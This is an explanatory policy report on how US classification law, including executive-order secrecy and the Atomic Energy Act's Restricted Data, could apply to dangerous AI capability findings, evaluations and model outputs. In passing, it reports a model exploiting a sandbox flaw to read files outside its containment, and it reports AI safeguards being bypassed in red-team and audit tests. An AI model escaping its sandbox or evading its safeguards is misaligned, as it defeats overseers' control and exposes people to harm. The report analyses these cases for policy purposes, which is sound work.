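# Government classification of dangerous AI capability findings

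## Capability findings and how American secrecy rules work

A capability finding is a test result that shows what an AI model can do. Governments are concerned about findings of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to find and exploit flaws in widely used software or to give a novice real help towards a biological weapon. The developer or government laboratory that ran the test then has to decide whom to tell. Rival developers training similar models could benefit from the warning, as could allied governments and the firms whose software has the flaws. The public has an interest in knowing, but the finding would also interest people who want to cause harm.

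In the United States, the government can take that decision away from the finder by classifying the finding, or formally marking it secret so that only people the government has approved may see it. Except for nuclear weapons and a special rule for patents, its power to do this depends less on how dangerous a result is than on who produced it and for whom. A company that tests its own model on its own computers is mostly free to publish what it learns, while a government agency that runs the same test and gets the same result can keep it secret.

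### Where findings come from and what follows them

Testers first have to define what counts as dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), applies the word to a skill that "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". On this view, what matters is how much the model adds to what a particular person could already do. In biology, the answer can depend heavily on the task tested. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts using a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In another, 153 people did practical laboratory work, and help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed the multi-stage tasks. The first result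 alone would reasonably alarm an official, but the second might ease that concern somewhat, at least about novices using models of that generation.

Most findings start inside the companies. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, describes how they test. The simplest method compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, for instance, testers can usually stop investigating biological risk. If it does not, they look at bottlenecks, the skills that experts think hold attackers back, such as laboratory technique. The most demanding method simulates much of the attack. Novices work through a stand-in for the dangerous steps, some with the model and some without, and testers compare their success rates. All these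 results depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and extra training that testers use to get the model to show a capability, and a dangerous model can look harmless if this is done poorly.

Government testers work mainly by agreement with developers. The American unit is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the unit has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. Since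 June 2026 a presidential order, *Executive Order 14409* (2026) in the Federal Register, has also directed agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Developers can refuse government testing, as Britain discovered in September. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported that Anthropic had declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

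Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, is a well-documented example of what can follow a capability finding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests, states that the model could independently discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested the model. Anthropic then decided against general release and gave the model to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, for defensive work only. It still published the system card, which states in a footnote that the company's safety policy had not required it to withhold the model.

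Anthropic took less drastic measures with later models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model that the company offers in two forms. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everybody, while organisations doing defensive or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. Outside testers' results also reach the public through the company. When a testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox (the sealed-off environment meant to contain it) and read files outside, Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and published it. A dangerous finding usually leads to safeguards, a narrower release and a public report, and in all these cases the company chose those measures itself.

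### Levels, clearances and need to know

The general rules on official secrets come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which federal regulations were still applying in July 2026. An official may mark information Confidential if its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The three levels differ only in those adjectives, so the choice between them depends a good deal on judgement, but the official must be able to identify or describe the damage. The order requires the lower level if there is significant doubt about which one applies, and forbids classification if there is significant doubt about whether it is needed.

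Only an original classification authority, an official who holds the power from the President directly or by delegation, can make the first decision to classify information. Anyone who later paraphrases or summarises a classified document must carry its marking over to the new text, which is called derivative classification. This rule applies to the staff of government contractors as well as civil servants. For example, an engineer at an AI company who summarises a Secret test result in a memo must mark the memo Secret.

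A person must meet three conditions to see classified information. An agency must have found the person eligible, which is what people usually mean by a personnel clearance. The person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. The person must also have a need to know the particular information, meaning that he or she requires it to perform or assist in a lawful government function. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not give its holder access to every Top Secret file. The third condition is hard to apply to commercial AI. A developer has a strong reason to know about a danger if it wants to fix its own product, but whether fixing the product assists a government function is debatable.

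A company needs its own approval, called a facility clearance, before it or its employees can have access to classified information. *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets the conditions. A government contracting agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, which cannot apply for itself, and the company must need the access for a legitimate requirement of the US government or a foreign one. It must be organised under American law and located in the United States or its territories, and foreign owners must not have so much influence over it that clearing it would be inconsistent with the national interest. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for guarding against insider threats must hold clearances. A facility clearance lets the company see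 classified material, but storing it requires separate permission. A start-up with no government business and a foreign lead investor could train a very capable model and still fail several of these tests. Even a company that passes them may wait months for its clearances.

### Classified, confidential and unpublished

People often call a finding "secret" when nobody has classified it. Much of what the public does not know about AI models is confidential under a contract between a developer and a tester, and a party that breaches the contract by talking risks a lawsuit. (This is unrelated to the classification level Confidential.) The government can also be bound to keep a developer's information confidential. Under Executive Order 14409, agencies would get early access to models, subject to nondisclosure requirements that protect the developer. The parties to a contract can agree to release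 each other at any time, but classified information stays classified until an authorized official declassifies it or a date set for its release arrives. Someone who leaks classified information may face criminal penalties.

Other findings are unpublished but not classified. Anthropic redacted parts of its risk report on Mythos Preview, but it also made the redacted text available to its technical employees, promised it to some external reviewers, and said it would ask all the reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. No law required any of this, and the company could restore the text at any time. Government results can have the same status. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed reports in June that the administration had directed CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. Such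 an instruction does not classify the results, because classification requires a decision by an authorised official on grounds that the classification order allows.

Controlled unclassified information is another category, covering unclassified government material that a law or policy lets an agency restrict. The eCFR's *§ 117.3 Acronyms and Definitions* excludes whatever a private body keeps in its own systems, unless the material came from the government or someone created or held it on the government's behalf. A developer's private test logs are therefore outside this category too.

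Some government testers do publish their findings. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, disclosed that its investigators had developed detailed plans for attacks with the help of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, despite the products' safeguards (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). Public accounts differ on a test of Anthropic's Mythos model with American intelligence agencies. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), told a committee hearing on 11 June that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) then quoted an unnamed official, who said that the model had *identified* certain vulnerabilities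 within hours, which did not mean that it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment. Breaking into a system is a very different capability from finding a weakness in it, and outsiders had no test report to help them decide between the two accounts.

### Three legal routes to secrecy

One route is the Atomic Energy Act, a statute written for nuclear secrets. It makes a broad class of information about nuclear weapons and nuclear material secret under the name Restricted Data. Such information is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment of its creation, without anyone having to start the process. The Act also covers information that private companies produce for themselves. The eCFR's *§ 117.13 Classification* notes that the Energy Department may classify privately generated Restricted Data.

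Under the Invention Secrecy Act, the process begins when an inventor files a patent application. If a defence agency reviews the application and concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office issues a secrecy order, which blocks the patent and forbids the inventor from disclosing the invention. The order can apply even if the government did not fund the work and owns no part of it, but the patent office has no application to act on if a company never files one.

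To classify information under an executive order, an official must hold classification authority. The information must fall into one of eight listed categories, three of which fit AI findings well: scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure, and the development of weapons of mass destruction. It must also be "owned by, produced by or for, or … under the control of" the government, which excludes most of what a private company discovers on its own.

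For AI, this last condition matters most. Suppose that a developer finds in its own tests that a model can take over a power company's network, and that CAISI, testing the same model a week later, finds the same. An official can classify CAISI's result, because a government body produced it, but not the developer's, so identical sentences may lawfully appear in a Secret report and on a company website. The two results become harder to separate if the company's cleared employees read the government report. Whatever they write from it carries the government's marking, and the company may find it hard to show which of its later statements rest on its own work alone. The industrial security rules give cleared contractors some protection. If a contractor originates new information outside a classified contract, the government can classify it only if it incorporates classified information that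 the contractor had already seen, and only if the government also owns it, controls it or had it produced. A contractor that believes its own discovery ought to be secret must guard it and submit it to the interested agency, which has 30 days to decide under the 2009 order.

### Triggers

Under some AI safety rules, called triggers here, one developer's finding obliges that developer, or all developers, to pause or add safeguards. The safety frameworks that companies have published already contain triggers that bind the company itself. They name a capability threshold, such as giving a novice significant help with a biological weapon, and, as the Frontier Model Forum describes them, call for set safeguards or a new risk assessment once a model reaches it. A developer can follow such a rule without telling anyone, but then nobody else can know whether it did. A regulator can enforce the rule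 only if it learns that the model crossed the threshold. If the rule binds every developer, competitors have to learn this too. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, it published its reasons, which gave any competitor training a comparable model a cue to stop. Competitors would have had no such cue if Anthropic had withheld the model silently. Outsiders may not need the whole finding, and in particular may not need the elicitation method, but someone other than the developer that made the finding has to know that the threshold has been passed. If the finding is classified, that person must have a clearance and a need to know.

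## What a finding gives away and how long it can stay secret

Someone who needs to know that a model has crossed a threshold rarely needs the whole test report. A capability finding has five parts, each useful to different people. Suppose a tester finds that a new model can break into hospital networks. The bare fact is that the model can do this. The score is how often it succeeded, say in seven attempts out of ten. The test questions are the tasks it was given, in this case a simulated network and a goal for the attack. The elicitation method is how the tester got the model to perform. The harmful output is what the model produced, such as working code that exploits an unpatched flaw or, in a biology test, a design for a pathogen.

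| Part of the finding | What an attacker gains | What a rival developer gains | What a defender gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare fact | A reason to try | Assurance that work in this direction pays off | A reason to repair systems now |
| Score | A guide to which model to use and how many attempts to allow for | A mark to beat | A sense of how urgent the repairs are |
| Test questions | Practice material, and hints about which steps experts think matter | Training material | A way to check the result and to test other models |
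| Elicitation method | A way to get more out of models already in circulation | A cheap improvement to its own model | A way to reproduce the attack and try out safeguards |
| Harmful output | A weapon, or a large part of one | Little, beyond examples to train on | The details needed for a repair |

Attackers and defenders both gain most from a model's harmful output, such as a description of an unfixed software flaw. An attacker can use the description to break in, but the software's maker also needs it to write the fix. Knowing only that a model can find such flaws is much less useful to either. In April 2026, Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to more than 40 companies and organisations, but not to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to secure banks and power plants, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model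 could do, so the agency could pass on a warning, but without access it could not use the model to look for the flaws.

### The case for secrecy

A developer deciding how to use scarce computing power does not know in advance which skills its next model can learn. Once a competitor shows that a general-purpose model can build working attacks by itself, the developer can train for the same skill with much less risk of wasting money, even without seeing the competitor's code. Similarly, after Hiroshima every government knew that an atomic bomb would work. Events in 2026 are consistent with this argument. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.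 The timing does not prove that one announcement led to the other.

Methods are easier to copy than models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* examined scaffolds, the tools and instructions that people build around a model. In late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on a standard software engineering test by almost 40%. An attacker who obtains a scaffold can use it immediately, without training anything. Working out the method can also be most of the cost. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that they and their colleagues at the research group Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 getting GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser, including the cost of building a realistic offline environment. After that, a successful attack on each version cost about $1,000 in computing. Anyone who obtained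 their set-up would avoid most of the initial $100,000 cost.

If testers publish their questions, developers can train models on them, either deliberately or because the questions end up in text collected from the web. The score then stops measuring the skill, and the model may also learn some of the skill. A developer that also knows the pass mark can aim just below it. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. It measures scientific knowledge with two private sets of more than 280 questions each, one in chemistry and one in biology.

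Withholding a finding unnecessarily is also easier to correct than publishing one by mistake, because nobody can recall a finding after publication. Secrecy can be worthwhile even if it lasts only a few months. That was long enough for Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before malicious actors had comparable models, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

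This is a strong argument for protecting methods, test questions and harmful outputs, but a much weaker one for hiding the bare fact that a model has a dangerous capability. Glasswing's partners got their head start because Anthropic restricted access to the model, even though it had publicly announced what the model could do. OpenAI, the leading competitor, did not need that announcement as a hint. AISI saw some of its largest ever jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and OpenAI can hardly have built its model within weeks as a response. A dangerous capability is also hard to hide once a model is on sale, because customters can test the model themselves. Hiding it would also harm defenders. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* says they have "a limited window" for strengthening their systems, and they are unlikely to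 hurry if nobody tells them why.

### Mythos and the classified systems

When American intelligence agencies tested Mythos on their own classified systems, only part of the finding became public. Senator Warner disclosed the existence of the finding at the hearing on 11 June. The unnamed official quoted by Finley did so again on 23 June, adding that the test took place through Project Glasswing. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) described it as a red-team exercise, in which an organisation probes its own defences, and stressed that no outsider had broken in.

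Only part of the score became public. Warner and the official both spoke of hours, but neither said how many systems were tested or how many flaws were found. The other three parts stayed secret, since neither man, as reported, named a system, explained what tools or human help the model had, or described a flaw. An official could have classified the results under the 2009 order because a government body produced them and they concerned vulnerabilities in government systems. Neither man was reported as saying whether anyone had.

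A foreign intelligence service would have learned little about AI from this disclosure. Anthropic had already published the model's ability to exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and classified networks presumably run some of the same software. The new information was about the government, whose best-protected systems had weaknesses that a model could find within hours. That might encourage attackers, but they still would not know where to begin. It also gave other defenders a good reason to test their own systems. The vague score probably did more harm than the disclosure. Constantin wrote that a more dramatic version was spreading faster than the facts. The government could have corrected that version by confirming whether the model had broken in or only found weaknesses, without describing any of them.

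The value of hiding the bare fact also depends on whether other models can do the same work. In an open letter on 14 June, more than 100 security experts opposed the government's directive barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter appeared nine days before the official's account, so it was not a reply to news of the classified test. SC Media counted 126 signatures, including those of at least 26 current and former chief security officers. The signatories called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good at these tasks". The government worried that users could get round Fable's safeguards by asking it to read a body of code and fix the flaws. The signatories replied that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do similar work. They also asked for an "open, scientific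 and transparent process" of risk assessment, SecurityWeek reported.

Some people in the field were unconvinced by the letter. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security start-up, said its statements contradicted each other. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the directive, accused some signatories of playing down abilities that they had previously presented as a threat. Even the letter's organiser, Alex Stamos, made an exception. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he said only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn a proof that a flaw exists into a fully autonomous chain of attacks.

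Scores from August support both the letter and the exception. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On ExploitBench, which tests the building of attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Keeping secret that Mythos could find flaws would have been pointless by then, but details of how testers got it to build complete attacks might still have been worth protecting.

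### How long the secret lasts

GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Once an open-weight model matches a closed one, attackers no longer need the closed one, and the open-weight model's developer cannot monitor them or withdraw the copies. The lag between the leading closed models and the best open-weight ones therefore roughly measures how long a secret about a capability stays useful.

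AISI's trends report, which covered models released up to October 2025, used outside data to put the lag between open-weight models and the frontier at four to eight months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, used the institute's own measurements and found a lag in cyber of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from June 2026 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a newer figure for the later GLM-5.3, based on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. For general ability, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

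Suppose an official classifies a finding for one year, starting on the day the model comes out. If an open-weight model with the same ability arrives seven months later, the last five months of secrecy are useless because anyone can download that model. If the lag is four months, the last eight are useless. The year of secrecy therefore gives four to seven months of protection.

A one-year secret about Mythos Preview would have run from April 2026 to April 2027. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, so more than half of that year would have been left when the weights were due for release. By late September Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, judged that the model was strongly capable of building complete attacks autonomously. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.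 Anthropic has a commercial interest in publicizing the dangers of a free competitor, but other testers also took the model seriously. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models.

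Several things could lengthen the useful period. The lag is measured from release to release, so if the government tests a model two months before its release, the protection lasts six to nine months from the test. The two AISI comparisons also suggest that the hardest skills spread more slowly than average. And not every new open-weight model closes the gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, performed significantly below the most recent leading models.

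However, the true lag may be slightly shorter than AISI measured, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models. Secrecy is also much less useful against a competitor that is already at the frontier. By 23 June OpenAI had a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, that outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). A secret might last weeks against a competitor like that. The lag of a foreign government's private models is unknown, and according to the experts' letter, China probably had some better than those it had published. All these measurements concern cyber capabilities, and AISI warns against extrapolating from its results to other fields such as biology.

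### What time cures and what repairs cure

Other developers are training the same kind of model, so they will eventually rediscover the bare fact, reach the score and work out a similar elicitation method. An official could reasonably set an expiry date for these parts based on the measured lag, and make it earlier if an open-weight model catches up sooner than expected.

Test questions, by contrast, stay useful for as long as some leading models fail them. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI then built harder tests. In December the British government published AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reported that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest of these in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6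 Sol had failed every time. Once every leading model passes a test, keeping its questions secret does little for measurement, though they could still help someone train a weaker model.

A software flaw affects one program and stops being dangerous once users have installed the fix, however capable models become. Its secrecy should therefore end then and not on a fixed date. The fix can reveal the flaw, because attackers can study the changed code. Ament and colleagues had GLM-5.3 do this with fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, one of them within 12 hours, although similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed. The researchers recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. They told Mozilla about another flaw that the attacks relied on, and published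 three days after Mozilla fixed it on 27 October.

Keeping a flaw secret does not remove the need to fix it, because other people can find it too. Axios noted in June that, even without such models, researchers can already find many of the bugs that Mythos finds. The lag between leading models and free ones therefore sets a deadline for the fix. If a leading model released in January soon finds a flaw, the software's maker should get a fix to users by May, when, on the shortest estimate, an attacker could find the same flaw with a free model. A government that classified the flaw without telling the maker would waste that time.

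Unlike a software flaw, which an update can fix, a biological weapon design stays dangerous until people can get a vaccine or treatment, which may take years. Secrecy gives no guarantee here either, because a later model might produce the same design, but an attacker without the design would still have to find a capable model, get past its safeguards and recognise a correct answer. Secrecy without a fixed end date is easier to defend for these designs than for any of the other harmful outputs.

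## Restricted Data and the AI findings it already covers

Nuclear weapon designs, like biological ones, can stay dangerous for decades. The US Atomic Energy Act already keeps nuclear weapon designs secret indefinitely, as Restricted Data. An AI developer with no government contract or patent application could end up holding Restricted Data because its model wrote it.

Quist writes in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that physicists studying nuclear fission in the United States began voluntarily withholding papers in 1940, before any law required it. One paper reported how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which indicated that graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Quist thinks their programme might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American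 figure. This single result was worth hiding, but it mattered so much only because the Germans had made a mistake that publication would have corrected.

Congress wrote nuclear secrecy into law in 1946. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the bill would have left basic research free and restricted only the related technical information. The line between the two proved hard to draw, and the final Act controlled both. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which replaced it and is still in force, gave companies more access so that they could build reactors.

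### What the Act makes secret

The 1954 Act defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

According to Quist, such data is secret from birth because a new discovery about atomic energy might matter so much to national security that it requires control at once. On this reading, the government can release information from the Restricted Data category but has no power to add to it.

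The Energy Department, which inherited these powers from the Atomic Energy Commission, applies them somewhat differently in practice. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), officials presume that new information within the definition is secret until the director of the department's Office of Classification has examined it. The director may then classify it only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to the common defence and security. The director must consider, for instance, whether the information would help terrorists or hostile states, whether publishing it would benefit public debate, and whether it is so widely known that classifying it would damage the system's credibility. The director cannot classify information if there is significant doubt. Quist, writing about an earlier version of the rule, doubted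 that the Act allows officials this much discretion.

The regulations also presume that detailed designs of nuclear explosives and details of the critical steps in making nuclear material are secret, but that basic physics and general descriptions of production processes are not. A chatbot's outline of how a centrifuge enriches uranium is therefore probably not Restricted Data, but working details of the difficult parts may be. Findings about cyberattacks or pathogens generally fall outside the definition. However, the vulnerabilities of American nuclear weapons to sabotage or unauthorised use are presumed secret, so a model that found a software flaw in the controls of one of these weapons would probably have produced Restricted Data.

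### Access, offences and release

Only cleared people who need Restricted Data may see it. The commission had a full "Q" clearance and, under the 1954 Act, added a limited "L" clearance for information at the Confidential level. Defense Department staff and contractors can use their own department's clearance if a senior official certifies that their duties require access. The Act lets the government share the data with other countries only under special agreements. From 1955 the commission also issued permits that let companies see Restricted Data useful for their civilian nuclear work. Quist notes that someone without a clearance could create Restricted Data and then not be allowed to possess it.

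The criminal offences depend heavily on what a person intended or had reason to expect. Under the Act, which is part of the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, anyone who communicates Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Someone who only has "reason to believe" that others will use the data in those ways faces up to ten years and a fine of up to $50,000. Both offences apply even if the person obtained the data lawfully. Acquiring Restricted Data is a crime under these provisions only if the person intends the harm or the foreign advantage, so a user who asks a chatbot about bombs out of curiosity and receives Restricted Data has not committed that offence.

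A stricter rule applies to current and former officials, contractors, licensees and their employees. They commit an offence under the U.S. Code if they knowingly pass Restricted Data to someone they have reason to believe is unauthorised, even if they expect no harm. The penalty is much lighter, a fine of up to $12,500. The rule would cover an AI company that took on government contract work, along with its staff.

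If the Energy Department or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (which also inherited powers from the old commission) judges that someone is about to violate the Act, the U.S. Code allows the Attorney General to ask a court for an injunction forbidding it. For AI, this power may matter more than the criminal penalties, because prosecuting a developer after it has put a model's weights online would not undo the release.

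Information leaves the category when the department determines that it can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". Under the 1946 Act, information could be released only if publication would not adversely affect security, which was a harder test to pass. The U.S. Code requires the department to keep Restricted Data under continuous review. The department reviews its classification guides at least every five years and accepts declassification proposals from the public. Together with the Defense Department, it can also move facts about the military use of weapons into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name.

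The regulations do not allow Restricted Data to be declassified automatically on a date set in advance. An unauthorised disclosure does not automatically end the secrecy either, though the department will consider releasing the information if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough. People with access who see Restricted Data in a newspaper must not confirm that it is classified or accurate. These rules suit AI findings badly, because a piece of nuclear information that several companies' models could soon reproduce might remain legally secret long after the secrecy had stopped protecting anyone.

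In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule under which the regulations would lapse after five years unless the Secretary of Energy extended them. The rule was due to take effect on 13 July unless the department received significant adverse comments. If the regulations lapsed, the Act would remain in force, but protections that exist only in the regulations would end, including the main safeguard for private discoveries.

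### Private discoveries

Public interest groups have objected to the government classifying what private people work out for themselves. In response, the Department of Energy adopted a safeguard in 1998, now 10 CFR 1045.90. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. They must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice need not give any details, but it must protect the private party's interests as well as national security.

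It is unclear how this fits with the idea that Restricted Data is born secret. A company could argue that a bomb design written by its model is not Restricted Data until the Secretary has signed something. That would be risky, because a regulation cannot narrow an Act of Congress, and a court might ask only whether the design met the Act's definition. A cautious company would treat the design as secret and ask the department.

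The first notice under the safeguard appeared in the Federal Register (2001) in June 2001. It named SILEX, a process for enriching uranium with lasers, and announced that the Secretary had classified "certain elements" of it, without identifying them. The Australian company Silex Systems had been developing the process since 1992, and the American company USEC had bought the rights to evaluate and develop it in 1996. According to Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), the concern was that a process for enriching power-station fuel could also help somebody make material for weapons. An official described the classification as "non-adversarial" and said the owners would not contest it.

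Formal classification of a private invention has clearly been rare, but SILEX is not the only case. Secrecy News later said it was, then corrected itself. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who directed the department's Office of Classification, knew of at least one other, involving a technology similar to a different laser method of separating isotopes. Bryan Siebert, a former director, recalled that in the early 1970s the government had also treated as classified some laser fusion technology from a private company, KMS Fusion. They may have forgotten other cases.

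Officials have more often intervened informally. Weston-Dawkes described "a long history" of approaching people in the private sector whose work might need review. In 1972 the commission told anyone working on isotope separation to notify it once they had demonstrated a process. According to Quist, the commission asked *Scientific American* in 1950 to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and the magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. Quist also reports that four companies stopped their private research on gas centrifuges in the 1960s at the commission's request, and that the government has gone to court only once against a private party that refused to comply.

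### The Progressive case

In 1979, the freelance writer Howard Morland wrote an article for the magazine *The Progressive* explaining the hydrogen bomb. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* retells the case because it is relevant to AI. Morland interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and combined publicly available information. The combination revealed a piece of weapons physics that few people knew at the time.

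The government sued to stop publication. It accepted that the information was in the public domain, but argued that the danger lay in "concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". This argument has some merit, because a reader with a hundred true statements about bombs still has to work out which ones matter and how they fit together, and Morland had done that work. But the argument has no obvious limit, since most research combines things other people have already published.

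Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction that blocked the article while the case continued. American courts presume that bans on speech before publication are unconstitutional, but Warren reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would infringe the magazine's rights, while wrongly allowing it could help bring about a nuclear war. He paid less attention to whether the publisher had "reason to believe" that someone would use the data to injure the United States. In Zhang and Henderson's reading, he assumed this once he had accepted that the article could do harm.

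The magazine appealed, but before the higher court ruled, essentially the same information appeared elsewhere despite the injunction. The government dropped its suit and the injunction was lifted. As a result, no appeals court decided whether Congress can make a private person's own reasoning secret. The only ruling is a preliminary one by a single trial judge, which is useful to the government as a precedent but does not bind other courts.

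Secrecy News points out that the disputes with authors such as Morland concerned information the government had already generated and classified, while SILEX was a new invention. An AI model could produce either kind of information. If it reconstructed an old bomb design from physics papers, it would have done what Morland did. If it invented a cheaper way to enrich uranium, its developer would be in much the same position as Silex Systems.

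### When a model's output is secret

Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson, who work on AI and law at Princeton University, think the Act as it stands may well cover AI models. They argue that a model that gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled the instructions from public sources. They see "a high chance" of liability and add that the government could subpoena a developer to evaluate suspicious outputs.

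The risk of *criminal* liability is probably not high. *The Progressive* was a civil case about an article whose contents the publisher knew, whereas a developer that filters nuclear questions could still be surprised by its model's answer. To convict a developer of even the lesser offence, prosecutors would have to show that the developer had reason to believe somebody would use the data to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation. However, Zhang and Henderson point out that companies such as Anthropic have warned publicly about nuclear and other weapons risks from their models, and that the government could use those warnings as evidence. That would be perverse, because a company that tested its models and warned the public could be in more legal danger than one that did not test them.

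The weights of an open model are a harder case. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the weights, or perhaps only those responsible for the information, might be born secret if the public can retrieve nuclear information from them. The developer of a closed model can block the answers, so perhaps only the model's outputs would be secret. The practical part of this distinction is sound, since the developer of an open-weight model cannot block answers once people have downloaded it.

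It is much less clear how anyone would apply the idea to real weights. Developers cannot simply point to the numbers in a network that hold a bomb design. A model may also store no design and instead work one out from ordinary physics, which the regulations presume to be open. Zhang and Henderson ask at what point synthesis becomes classified if an AI system can reconstruct nuclear secrets by using tools. They give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 from public information. The government classified the work, but Phillips could presumably have written it again. A model that can derive a secret when asked is more like Phillips than like his paper, because it could produce the secret again, but millions of people might be able to download the model.

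Even if a court accepted that weights can be Restricted Data, an injunction would work only against a developer within the court's reach. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models. An American judge could perhaps stop an American website from hosting one of these models, but copies would remain available abroad.

Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises these questions, and to tell developers how to test for them. They argue that private conversations with officials may be enough for a few big companies, but smaller ones need a known procedure. They also warn that the Act may override state laws on the same risk. They were thinking of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, never enacted, that would have made developers liable for mass casualties from nuclear and other weapons.

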